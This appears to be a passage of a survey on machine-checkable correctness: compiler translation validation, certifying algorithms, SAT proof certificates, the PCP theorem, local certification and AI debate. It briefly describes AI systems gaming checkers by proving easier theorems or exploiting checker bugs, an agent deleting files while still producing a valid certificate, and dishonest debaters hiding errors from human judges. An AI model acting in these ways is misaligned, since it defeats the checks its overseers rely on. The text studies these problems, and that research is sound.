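Matching on four ticks doesn't prove that the programs will match on the fifth, so the validator needs induction. It must show that the programs match the first time the target reaches line 5, and that a match on one visit guarantees a match on the next. For the second part, suppose both programs have just output *n*. The target sets *previous* to *n* and starts again. If *n* ≤ 1, both programs read a new number and output it. If *n* > 1, both output *n* − 1. They therefore match on every tick. If the compiler had written *previous* < 1 in line 1, the proof would fail at once, because the target would begin by outputting 0 instead of reading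 a number.

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to the GNU C compiler. The validator compares the program before and after each stage of compilation and uses heuristics to work out what changed, without any help from the compiler. It could check many of the compiler's transformations of large programs, including the Linux kernel and the compiler itself. Necula estimated that building such a validator takes about as much effort as writing one stage of a compiler.

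A simulation relation is harder to find when the compiler rearranges the program. Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues (2003), in *VOC*, separate optimisations that preserve a program's structure from those that leave no clear match between points in the target and source, which need special rules. *Validation of Optimizing Compilers* describes a method with such rules and reports that validating a real compiler uncovered a bug in that compiler.

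### What a bounded validator leaves unchecked

Many compilers build on LLVM, which translates source code into an intermediate language and then improves it through a long series of transformations. The standard validator for these transformations is Alive2. It compares a function before and after a transformation, using an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying logical constraints, to look for an input on which the new version goes wrong. If no such input exists, the transformation is correct within the limits of the search. Lopes, Lee and colleagues, who built Alive2, reported in 2021 that running it on LLVM's own unit tests had revealed 47 new bugs. LLVM's developers now use it to check transformations before accepting them.

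"Goes wrong" needs an exact definition, because LLVM leaves the result of some operations undefined, and optimisations exploit that freedom. The new version therefore has to *refine* the old one, which does not always mean behaving identically. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the definition that Alive2 uses, which has three cases:

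- If the old version does something with no defined behaviour, such as dividing by zero, the new version may do anything.
- If the old version returns *poison*, LLVM's marker for an invalid result such as a forbidden overflow, the new version may return any value, but it must not do anything with undefined behaviour.
- If the old version returns an ordinary value, the new version must return the same value, again without undefined behaviour.

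Alive2 has three main limits. It checks integers of one fixed size at a time, so approval for 32-bit integers does not extend to 64-bit ones. It replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, so a check with eight copies will miss an error that first appears on the ninth pass. It also sometimes runs out of time. For example, rounded-down division never makes (*x* / *y*) × *y* greater than *x*, but Alive2 could not confirm this for 32-bit integers in two hours.

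A timeout lowers coverage, but it does less harm than the other two limits because nobody would mistake it for approval. When a bounded check passes, the developer has to remember what the bound was.

### Language models that write the proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean can handle loops of any length and integers of any size, but writing the proofs by hand is laborious. Liao and colleagues gave this work to a language model, GPT-5.5, in a system called Trivet. For each transformation, Trivet tries to prove it correct and to refute it at the same time. To prove it correct, Trivet generates a Lean theorem that the new version refines the old, fills in the routine parts of the proof, and leaves gaps for the model to complete. To refute it, the model proposes a specific input on which the transformation fails, and Trivet builds a Lean proof of the failure. When an attempt fails, Trivet sends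 Lean's error messages back to the model. Trivet gives a verdict only after Lean's kernel has accepted one of the proofs.

The model also has to supply loop invariants. One transformation replaced a loop with a single division. The old version divided *n* by *a*, rounded down to get *x*, and then counted how many times it could subtract *b* from *x*. The new version divided *n* by *a* × *b* directly. The model's invariant was, in essence,

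*q* + ⌊*x* / *b*⌋ = ⌊*n* / (*a* × *b*)⌋

where *q* is the number of subtractions so far and the brackets mean rounding down. Each subtraction raises *q* by 1 and lowers ⌊*x* / *b*⌋ by 1, so the left side never changes. When the loop ends, *x* is smaller than *b*, the second term is 0, and *q* equals the new version's answer. With *n* = 100, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, for example, *x* starts at 33 and both versions return 8.

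Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations based on real LLVM cases, half of them valid and half invalid. Trivet decided 147 correctly and left one undecided. For comparison, they had the model write the entire Lean proof without Trivet's partly completed version.

| Task | Decided | Mean time | Mean cost | Mean cost if the model writes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a valid transformation, no loop | 60 of 60 | 11 minutes | $1.47 | $13.23 |
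| Refute an invalid one, no loop | 60 of 60 | 1 minute | $0.08 | $3.15 |
| Prove a valid transformation with a loop | 14 of 14 | 29 minutes | $2.93 | $12.70 |
| Refute an invalid one with a loop | 13 of 14 | 2 minutes | $0.24 | $2.29 |

The costs cover only the cases that the model could solve both with and without Trivet. It could solve another 26 only with Trivet's help, and if those were harder, the true averages are higher. Even so, most of the saving came from ordinary software that narrowed down what the model had to prove.

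On 30 valid transformations with fixed-size integers and no loops, Trivet proved all 30 and Alive2 proved 20. The researchers had chosen half of the cases because they were hard for Alive2, so this result doesn't show how often it usually fails. On the 15 easy cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes. Developers should therefore try a solver like Alive2 first and use a language model only when the solver fails to find a proof.

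The undecided case shows how an error can look right. The old version started at 0 and added *x* to it *n* times, and the new version returned *x* × *n*. The two always agree for ordinary numbers. But if *n* is 0 and *x* is poison, the old version never uses *x* and returns 0, while the new version multiplies by poison and returns poison. The model used up its five attempts without finding this input. Trivet still did not accept the transformation, because no valid proof of it exists. A holistic judge that missed the problem might well have approved it.

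Besides Lean's kernel, Trivet requires trusting the program that writes the theorem and a Lean description of what LLVM's instructions mean, which the researchers had to extend themselves. Trivet rejects any proof that changes the theorem, leaves a step unproved or adds a new axiom, since the model could otherwise pass by proving something easier. It does not yet handle memory operations or numbers with decimal places, and it handles only loops of one simple form.

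### What this means for checking AI reasoning

None of these checkers reads the producer's explanation of why the code is right. A comment such as "this loop has been carefully verified" cannot affect the verdict because it doesn't change the formula that a verification-condition generator produces. By contrast, a false label on the answer often misled the model verifiers that Yeadon and colleagues tested.

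The producer still controls the invariants and the proof that the checker reads, but the checker tests them against fixed rules, so how convincing they sound makes no difference. The remaining risk is a bug in the trusted base. Appel and colleagues point out that an attacker can study a copy of the checker and design a proof to exploit a flaw in it, which is much more dangerous than a flaw someone might run into by accident. An AI system that gets many attempts against the same checker could also exploit a flaw, even without intending to. This is a strong reason to keep the trusted base small.

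Two parts of the design could carry over to reasoning in prose. First, the recipient can work out what needs to be shown from the step itself, ignoring the generator's description of it. Second, the generator can supply hints that the checker tests before using. A step's stated premises could serve as such hints, as loop invariants do for code.

The comparison fails at the generator of verification conditions. Machine instructions have exact meanings, so the generator can compute what needs proving. For a paragraph of ordinary reasoning, a person or a model has to work this out, and persuasive wording could influence them. If a system first translates the reasoning into a formal language and then checks it by fixed rules, persuasive wording can affect only the translation.

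Even a perfect checker guarantees only what the policy states. If line 3 of the array program subtracted each number instead of adding it, the program would return the wrong answer. The formula would stay the same and the same proof would pass, because the policy covers only which addresses the program reads. A packet filter that rejected every packet would also be safe by Necula and Lee's policy. Translation validation uses a much more demanding specification, the whole source program, but it does not check the source itself, so a correct translation reproduces any mistake in it.

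## How can an algorithm prove that its answer is right?

A *certifying algorithm* returns each answer with a *witness*, a certificate that the answer is correct for the given input. The witness applies to that single answer, whereas the proof in proof-carrying code applies to the program. The check doesn't depend on how the algorithm found the answer, so an answer that passes is correct even if the program has bugs.

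### An answer, a witness and a checker

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, start from a specification ψ(*x*, *y*), which holds when *y* is a correct answer to the input *x*. In the simplest case, where every input is allowed, a certifying algorithm takes *x* and returns an answer *y* and a witness *w* that pass a test W(*x*, *y*, *w*). The test has to meet three conditions:

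- If W(*x*, *y*, *w*) holds, then ψ(*x*, *y*) holds.
- It is easy to decide whether W(*x*, *y*, *w*) holds.
- The first condition has a simple proof, so a user can see why the witness settles the matter.

McConnell and colleagues do not formally define "easy" or "simple." They suggest that "easy" could mean the checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of its input, or that someone can formally prove the checker correct. The user does not need to know why a witness always exists or how to find one, which is often the difficult part.

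These conditions rule out checking an answer by rerunning the program. If the witness were a full record of the computation and the checker confirmed every step, this would establish only that the program gives this answer. Showing that the answer is right would also require a proof that the program is correct, so the third condition would fail. A checker that solved the problem from scratch by its own method would fail the second condition.

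A record of a program's run counts as a certificate if it comes with a formal proof that the program is correct. McConnell and colleagues use this to show that any deterministic program with such a proof has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. They admit that this is impractical, because people turn to certifying algorithms when proving a program correct is infeasible.

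The checker also needs its own copy of the input. To check a sorting program, for example, it must confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If it checked only the order, a program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass.

### Three witnesses

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division with remainder:

- 252 = 1 × 198 + 54
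- 198 = 3 × 54 + 36
- 54 = 1 × 36 + 18
- 36 = 2 × 18

The extended version of the algorithm also records how to build each remainder from the original numbers, and ends with 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The witness is the pair 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers (252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18) and that the equation is true. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so none can be larger than 18.

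Both checks are necessary. A faulty program that answered 9 would pass the division check but could not supply an equation, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. A program that answered 36 could supply the equation 36 = 8 × 252 − 10 × 198, but it would fail the division check because 36 does not divide 198.

The second example is about graphs, which consist of points and edges that join pairs of points. A graph is *bipartite* if each point can be given one of two colours so that every edge joins points of different colours. The witness for a yes answer is the colouring, which the checker verifies by looking at each edge once. The witness for a no answer is a closed loop with an odd number of edges. The colours would have to alternate around the loop, so after an odd number of edges the starting point would need both colours.

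A small change to the usual colouring method produces both witnesses. Suppose five points A, B, C, D and E form a ring. The algorithm colours A red, its neighbours B and E green, and their neighbours C and D red. It then finds an edge between C and D, which are both red. It reached C from B and D from E, so it traces both paths back to A and returns the five-edge loop.

The third example is linear programming, which looks for the largest value of a sum under constraints that are also sums. Suppose a workshop earns 3 euros per chair and 5 per table. A chair takes one hour of sawing and one of painting, while a table takes one hour of sawing and three of painting. The workshop has 4 hours for sawing and 6 for painting. With *x* chairs and *y* tables, the problem is:

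- maximise 3*x* + 5*y*
- subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 4 and *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6, with *x* and *y* at least 0

Three chairs and one table satisfy the constraints and earn 14 euros. To prove that no plan earns more, the algorithm supplies one multiplier per constraint, here 2 and 1. Twice the first constraint plus the second gives 3*x* + 5*y* ≤ 14. The multipliers are a solution to a second linear program, called the *dual*, which looks for the lowest upper bound obtainable in this way. In general, for a problem that maximises *cx* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, the multipliers *u* must be at least 0 and satisfy *uA* ≥ *c*. Then

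*cx* ≤ *uAx* ≤ *ub*

for every allowed *x*, so a plan that earns exactly *ub* is optimal. This argument is short. Proving that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is an optimum is harder, but the checker does not need that proof.

Linear programming software usually works with rounded numbers, so it can return wrong results. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy in which the software finds a candidate solution with fast, rounded arithmetic, and a checker then recomputes that solution and its dual exactly.

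### The faulty planarity test

The approach owes much to a bug in LEDA, a software library that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began building in 1989. In 1991 they added a program to test whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that someone could draw it on paper with no edges crossing. The program implemented a well-known algorithm that had been proved correct, and it passed tests on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher needed some days to find the bug.

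Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check. For planar graphs, their program already did this by returning an *embedding*, which lists the edges around each point in order. If the graph is connected, a checker can count the regions *f* that the embedding describes and test whether they satisfy Euler's formula, *n* + *f* = *m* + 2, where *n* is the number of points and *m* is the number of edges.

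By Kuratowski's theorem, every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the edges, and that pattern serves as the witness. One pattern has five points, all joined to one another. The other has two groups of three points, with every point joined to all three in the other group. Planar graphs contain neither pattern, so the faulty program could not have produced a valid witness for its wrong answer.

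The fast methods for finding these patterns looked too complicated to implement, so Mehlhorn and Näher first used a slow one. It deletes each edge in turn and puts it back if the graph has become planar. The edges left at the end form the pattern. They later developed a fast method of their own. In the finished library, the planarity program has about 900 lines, while the checker for embeddings has 35 and the checker for Kuratowski's patterns has 95.

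Writing checkers also exposed gaps in LEDA's specifications. An early program for analysing a graph's connectivity assumed that every point had at least one edge, but nobody had written this down.

### Why a no can need a longer proof than a yes

In all three worked examples, the witness is short whatever the answer is. That isn't true of *satisfiability*, or SAT. A SAT problem has variables that can be true or false, and a list of *clauses*. Each clause is a set of alternatives, such as "*p* or not *q*", at least one of which must be true. A SAT solver looks for values that satisfy every clause. Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware and software designs.

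If the answer is yes, the values are the witness, and the checker goes through the clauses once. If the answer is no, the solver has to rule out every combination of values, and 100 variables have more than 10³⁰ combinations. Solvers derive new clauses that each rule out many combinations at once, so they don't have to try them one by one. The list of derived clauses can serve as a proof.

Suppose the clauses are "*p* or *q*", "*p* or not *q*", "not *p* or *q*" and "not *p* or not *q*". A proof has two steps:

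1. Add the clause "*p*". To check this, assume that *p* is false. The first clause then requires *q* to be true and the second requires it to be false, so *p* must be true.
2. Add the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never hold. With *p* true, the third clause requires *q* and the fourth forbids it.

The checker tests each step by following only forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. This takes little work because the checker never has to guess. The induction behind local checking then extends the guarantee from each step to the whole proof.

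The standard format, *DRAT*, also allows steps that do not follow logically but cannot turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. Suppose the task is to divide some numbers into two groups, and the rules treat the groups alike. The rules don't require the number 10 to be in the first group, but if there is a solution, swapping the groups gives another, and one of the two has 10 in the first group. The solver may therefore assume that 10 is there. The checker has a fixed test for such steps. DRAT also lets a proof delete clauses that are no longer needed, which speeds up checking.

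### A proof of almost 200 terabytes

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used a SAT solver to settle the open question of whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. They showed that such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

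They used one variable per number, which is true if the number is in the first group, and two clauses per triple. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the three to be in the first group, and the other requires at least one to be in the second.

| | Numbers up to 7,824 | Numbers up to 7,825 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A division exists | No division exists |
| Witness | The division itself | A DRAT proof |
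| Size | Under 1 kilobyte, at one bit per number | Almost 200 terabytes |
| Time to check | About a second | About 16,000 processor hours |

The solver split the second problem into a million cases, and the search took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processors. The proof was too large to share even after compression to 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues instead published 68 gigabytes of instructions for splitting up the cases, from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours. A separate proof shows that the million cases cover every possibility.

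They describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" that gives people no direct understanding. No one could check this one by reading it, so holistic judgment can't be used here.

The trusted base includes the 19-line program that turns the mathematical question into clauses. If the program had left out a triple, the result would still stand, because adding the missing clauses could not make an unsolvable problem solvable. But if it had included a false triple, the solver might have proved something about the wrong question.

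The checker is also part of the trusted base. A *formally verified* checker comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs, and a proof assistant has checked that proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how researchers used such a checker on the Pythagorean result. The proof they regenerated took up 175 terabytes. Converting it to a more detailed format, which made checking simpler, increased it to 389 terabytes. Regenerating the proof took 508 days of processor time, converting it took 871, and checking it took 2,608.

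### What solver competitions demand

SAT solvers are complicated programs tuned for speed, so bugs are a constant risk. The annual SAT Competition began to require proofs in 2013, in special tracks for solvers that could prove their "no" answers. The following year it adopted DRAT as the single proof format (SAT Competition, *Certified UNSAT*, 2014).

Solvers in the main track must now provide certificates for both answers. The organisers disqualify a solver for a wrong certificate as well as for a wrong answer (SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*). Solvers whose techniques cannot yet produce certificates must enter an experimental track, where they win an award only if they also beat top solvers from the main track (SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*). The 2026 competition offered a choice of formally verified checkers (listed in SAT Competition's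 *Output Format*).

Verified checking also takes much less computing time than it used to. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first formally verified system that checks proofs while many processors are still searching and sharing clauses. Its running time is less than 20 percent longer than that of the same approach with an unverified checker.

That figure leaves out the overhead of producing and checking proofs in the first place, which can be larger. In the 2026 competition, the parallel solver Mallob solved 301 problems on 800 processors. A version that checked its proofs as it ran did significantly worse, according to SAtRes (2026), the research group that entered both. The checked version used a different solver internally, so checking may not explain the whole gap.

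Certificates make it possible to use solvers that AI systems write. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had agents based on Claude models repeatedly rewrite leading solvers from 2024, each tens of thousands of lines long. Their best version solved 347 of the problems from the 2025 competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same hardware. During development, four versions failed the checks on their answers or proofs, and the system discarded them automatically, without anyone having to read the new code.

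Producing a certificate can be harder than finding the answer. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a solver for a related class of problems, with no human-written code. The solver solved nearly as many test problems as mature solvers did. The hardest part was getting it to produce proofs that Lean would accept. This took significant human guidance, and the solver still failed to produce acceptable proofs for a number of problems.

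### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

A certificate can show that an answer is right even when the reasoning that produced it was wrong. In the tank example, a local checker would reject a trajectory that reached the correct answer, 30 minutes, through two mistakes. A checker that looks only at the answer would accept it after calculating that in 30 minutes 360 litres flow in and 120 leak out, leaving exactly 240. It would reject an answer of 15 minutes without finding the wrong step.

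The answer can also come from a *heuristic*, a method that isn't guaranteed to find the best one. McConnell and colleagues cite a tour through 85,900 cities that a program found this way. Other researchers then proved that no shorter tour exists by dividing the possible tours into groups and showing that every tour in each group was at least as long.

If only the answer matters and a certificate is available, the verifier can ignore the trajectory, including any text that might hide an error. The generator can also keep its method secret, which McConnell and colleagues consider an advantage for companies that sell software.

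Checking a certificate works only if the certificate covers everything that matters. Each certificate proves only that one answer is right, so the verifier has to check every answer separately. It also doesn't show what an AI agent did to reach the answer. An agent could delete someone's files to free up memory and still produce a valid certificate.

### When no short witness is known

Some questions probably do not have a short witness for every answer. McConnell and colleagues point out that if both the yes and the no answers to a question have short witnesses that are quick to check, the question belongs to both of the problem classes NP and coNP. "Short" and "quick" mean that size and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If satisfiability belonged to both classes, the classes would be identical, which most researchers doubt. Individual problems can still have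 short proofs, as the four-clause example does.

The same difficulty affects many searches for the best solution. A delivery route is a short witness that a van can visit every customer by driving at most 100 kilometres. In general, no short witness is known for the claim that the van can't do it in 99. An AI system can therefore easily prove that its route meets a distance target, but may be unable to prove that no route is shorter.

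Sometimes a short certificate exists but takes a long time to find. Giving a factor is enough to show that a number is not prime. Vaughan Pratt found a short certificate for primes only in 1975. For a prime p, it relies on the prime factors of p − 1, each of which needs its own certificate.

Other witnesses are short only because they depend on an assumption that goes unchecked. To show that 50 is not in a sorted list, a program can point to two neighbouring entries, such as 47 and 53. This proof works only if the list really is sorted, and checking that means reading the whole list, which removes the advantage of a quick search.

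A random test can sometimes replace a witness. Suppose a program multiplies two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. McConnell and colleagues describe a method by Freivalds that picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. In arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, a wrong *C* fails the test at least half the time, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to redo the multiplication the ordinary way. The program must not have access to the random columns in advance, because it could then produce a wrong *C* that passes.

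## Can every argument be put into a locally checkable form?

The *PCP theorem* (1992), named for "probabilistically checkable proofs", shows that a computer can rewrite any complete formal proof so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits of it. The theorem makes random checking possible for formal proofs in general, as Freivalds's test does for multiplication. Informal arguments have no such guarantee. One substitute is *debate*, in which a second AI system picks the step for the verifier to check, but this can fail if the second system cannot find the error either.

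### Spreading one error across the whole proof

If an ordinary proof has an error in only one step, a spot check will usually miss it. The PCP theorem shows that proofs can be written in a form that avoids this problem.

Suppose someone claims that a statement has a formal proof of at most *n* symbols. If the claim is true, the proof can be encoded so that the verifier always accepts it. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects any text at least half the time. The number of bits the verifier reads does not grow with *n*. With ten independent rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is less than one in a thousand.

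A simple encoding, much too long for practical use, shows how this is possible. It treats the proof as a string of 0s and 1s and lists the sum of every possible selection of bits, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The table compares two strings that differ only in the second bit.

| Bits added together | Sum for 101 | Sum for 111 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
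| Third | 1 | 1 |
| First and second | 1 | 0 |
| First and third | 0 | 0 |
| Second and third | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

Changing one bit changes four of the eight entries. More generally, any two different strings of equal length differ in exactly half of their entries. We can show this by choosing a position where the strings differ and pairing each selection that leaves it out with the same selection plus that position. The strings' entries differ for exactly one selection in each pair.

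The verifier then makes two kinds of check:

- **Is the text a list of sums?** The verifier picks two selections at random and reads their entries, along with the entry for the bits that belong to exactly one of the two. In a true list, the first two entries add up to the third. A text that nearly always passes must match a true list almost everywhere.
- **Does the string obey the rules of proof?** Suppose each rule requires certain bits to add up to 0. The verifier adds together a random choice of rules. If the string breaks any rule, the total is 1 half the time, because including or leaving out a broken rule flips the total. The total is itself a sum of bits, so the verifier can work it out from two randomly placed entries.

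Real proofs also need rules that multiply bits, so the full construction adds a second list, containing sums of products, and a test that the two lists match. Even without the second list, a 100-bit proof would need more than 10³⁰ entries. The PCP theorem uses shorter encodings, which are longer than the original proof by at most a fixed power of *n*.

Unlike in error masking, a generator cannot hide a broken rule among correct ones, because the random total is wrong half the time whether one rule in ten is broken or one in a million.

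The method works only for fully formal statements, because the verifier needs the exact equations that a valid proof would satisfy. A step such as "the leak is small, so we can ignore it" can't be written as an equation until someone defines "small". The generator must also fix the whole text before the verifier picks random positions to check. A rejection does not show where the error is, and nobody could find it by reading the encoded text.

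For AI reasoning, the theorem therefore saves effort in checking a formal proof, when the harder task is producing one. Anyone who has a complete formal proof can usually run an ordinary checker on all of it, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did with 17 million lines.

### How much material a local check needs

Local checks can need a great deal of extra material, and researchers in distributed computing have measured how much for claims about networks. Korman, Kutten and Peleg, in *Proof labeling schemes*, set up the problem. Each node of a network runs the same small check, using only its own label and what its immediate neighbours show it. An untrusted prover writes the labels. A scheme works if it meets two conditions:

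- If the claim about the network is true, some set of labels makes every node accept.
- If the claim is false, at least one node rejects, whatever the labels are.

*Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) gives the example of proving that a network is a single line of nodes and not a ring. Without labels this is impossible, because a node in the middle of a long line has two neighbours, just like every node in a ring. The prover can label each node with its distance from one end. A node labelled 0 checks that it has only one neighbour, and every other node checks that one neighbour's label is lower by 1 and that any other neighbour's is higher by 1. No labels can make a ring pass, because a node with the smallest label always fails its check. If its label is 0, it has two neighbours instead of one. Otherwise, it has no neighbour with a lower label.

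Some claims need much less. Proving that a network is bipartite takes only one bit per node. The prover labels each node 0 or 1 to give its colour in a two-colouring, and each node checks that all its neighbours have the other colour. If the network is bipartite, a valid colouring exists and every node accepts it. If every node accepts, the labels form a valid colouring, so no labels can make a non-bipartite network pass.

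Proving that a network is *not* bipartite takes longer labels than proving that it is. A certifying algorithm can show that a network is not bipartite by outputting a loop with an odd number of links, but in local checking most nodes may be far from the loop, and they need evidence that it exists. In *Locally Checkable Proofs*, Göös and Suomela (2011) have the prover choose one node on the loop as leader. Every label contains the leader's name and the node's distance from the leader along a tree, which lets the nodes confirm that there is exactly one leader. Labels on the loop also record the number of links from the leader around the loop, so the leader can check that the loop returns to it after an odd number of links. Each name or distance takes about log *n* bits in a network of *n* nodes, or about 20 bits for a million nodes.

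Göös and Suomela also prove that shorter labels cannot work. If labels were much shorter than log *n*, there would be too few to tell all the possible odd rings apart. Someone could then cut open two odd rings of equal size with matching labels around the cuts and join them into one large ring. Every node would have the same surroundings as before, so it would still accept. But the large ring would have an even number of nodes and therefore be bipartite, so the nodes would have accepted a false claim.

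The claim that needs the longest labels is that a network has a *symmetry*, meaning that some of its nodes can trade places without changing which nodes are linked. If two copies of a network with no symmetry are joined by a long line of nodes, the result is symmetric, because the two ends can trade places. Information about one end can reach the other only through the labels on the line. If two different networks produced the same labels on the line, someone could attach one network to each end, and every node would accept the result even though it has no symmetry. The labels on the line must therefore identify the network at the ends, which takes a number of bits proportional to *n*².

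| Claim about a connected network of *n* nodes | Bits needed per label |
|---|---|
| Two colours are enough | 1 |
| Two colours are not enough | Proportional to log *n* |
| Three colours are enough | 2 |
| Three colours are not enough | Between about *n*² / log *n* and *n*² |
| The network has a symmetry | Proportional to *n*² |

A small change to a claim can greatly increase the size of the labels needed to certify it. As *Reductions in local certification* (2025) notes, labels of about log *n* bits can certify that a network of *n* nodes is planar, meaning that it can be drawn with no links crossing. Certifying that it can be drawn with each link crossing at most one other requires labels that grow as a power of *n*.

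In a network of *n* nodes, a label of about *n*² bits can hold a map of the entire network. For 1,000 nodes, the map takes roughly half a million bits. Each node can check that its neighbours have the same map and that the map matches its own surroundings, and then use the map to test the claim. Any claim about a connected network that a computer can decide can be put into a locally checkable form this way, but in the worst case each "local" check covers the whole network. *Optimal local certification on graphs of bounded pathwidth* (2025) points out that, for symmetry, no method can shrink the labels by more than a constant factor. Feuilloley therefore suggests that label size measures how local a property is.

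These figures do not apply directly to written reasoning, because a step can cite premises from anywhere in the text, while a node can use only what is next to it. A similar problem still arises when a step depends on the whole argument. For example, "we have now covered every case" depends on all the cases, so its stated premises may take up most of the text.

Adding an opponent can greatly shorten the labels needed for local checks. *A Hierarchy of Local Decision* (Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and Hirvonen, 2016) adds a "disprover" that also writes labels, to which the prover can respond. The labels needed to certify that a graph with *n* nodes has a symmetry then shrink from about *n*² bits to about log *n*, because the prover no longer has to answer every possible objection in advance. Some claims still cannot be certified with labels this short, however many turns the two sides take.

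### Debate and the search for the disputed step

Debate applies the same idea to arguments in ordinary language. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions people cannot answer themselves. One system gives an answer and splits its argument into sub-claims. A second system disputes one of them, the first splits that one further, and so on until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one.

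In the tank example, the opponent would dispute the net rate of 16, and the judge would have to check only that step. The circular confirmation in step 4 would never come up.

Debate is thus a form of local checking in which an opponent chooses which step the judge checks. The judge never examines the other steps, so the verdict depends on whether the opponent can find any false sub-claim. In the original theory, the opponent always can, because both systems are assumed to have unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a judge with limited time can settle questions whose full argument would be exponentially long.

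### Obfuscated arguments

Real systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limits by offering an argument in which at least one step is wrong but neither side can tell which. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in *Debate update* (2020).

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest side argues that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false. But if an opponent always knew which one, they could repeat the question with new values of *X*, halving the range each time, and find a factor after about a thousand answers. The honest side can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

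A judge might reasonably distrust that argument, since the dishonest side has chosen a needlessly hard way to answer an easy question. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice. They were more concerned that, in debates between people on physics problems, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied.

The debater chooses sub-claims that help defend the answer. Each is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, so at least one is almost certainly false. The debater can use the false sub-claim to defend the wrong answer without knowing which one it is.

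Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. In one honest argument about physics, about 30 claims made up less than half of the full structure. Judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of the smallest claims to favour the honest side. If 30 independent claims are each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74 percent. A dishonest opponent can therefore object that there must be a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated argument. The judge can't accept or reject all such arguments without getting some of them wrong.

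Obfuscation is a problem when an argument is too long to check in full and someone has to choose where to look. It differs from error masking because even a judge who ignored all later text might never reach the wrong step. It does not undermine the induction behind local checking, which requires the verifier to check every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument they can't check in full only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw. That requires the argument to be fairly short, or so robust that its conclusion could be false only if many steps were wrong.

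*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, so they can no longer develop only the disputed part.

### Prover-estimator debate

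A newer design does not require the opponent to find the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving presented it in 2025, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version. A *prover* defends an answer, and an *estimator* only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator assigns it a probability.
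2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If those figures imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains in proportion to the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses if it did not.
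5. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the estimator's figures.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Rewards grow each round, so exposing a bad estimate late in the debate can make up for earlier losses.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can defeat the argument without finding the false sub-claim, by giving each a 90 percent chance of being true while also predicting that exactly one is false, which means the argument as a whole fails. If the prover picked a sub-claim at random for a person to judge and bet that 90 percent was too low, it would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero.

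However, a dishonest estimator can use the same figures against an honest argument in which all ten sub-claims are true. An honest prover would gain 0.1 on any of them. But if each sub-claim has ten sub-claims of its own, the estimator can divide its false doubt among them and be wrong by only 0.01 on each. After five rounds, the error on each sub-claim is one in 100,000, too small for a human judge to notice.

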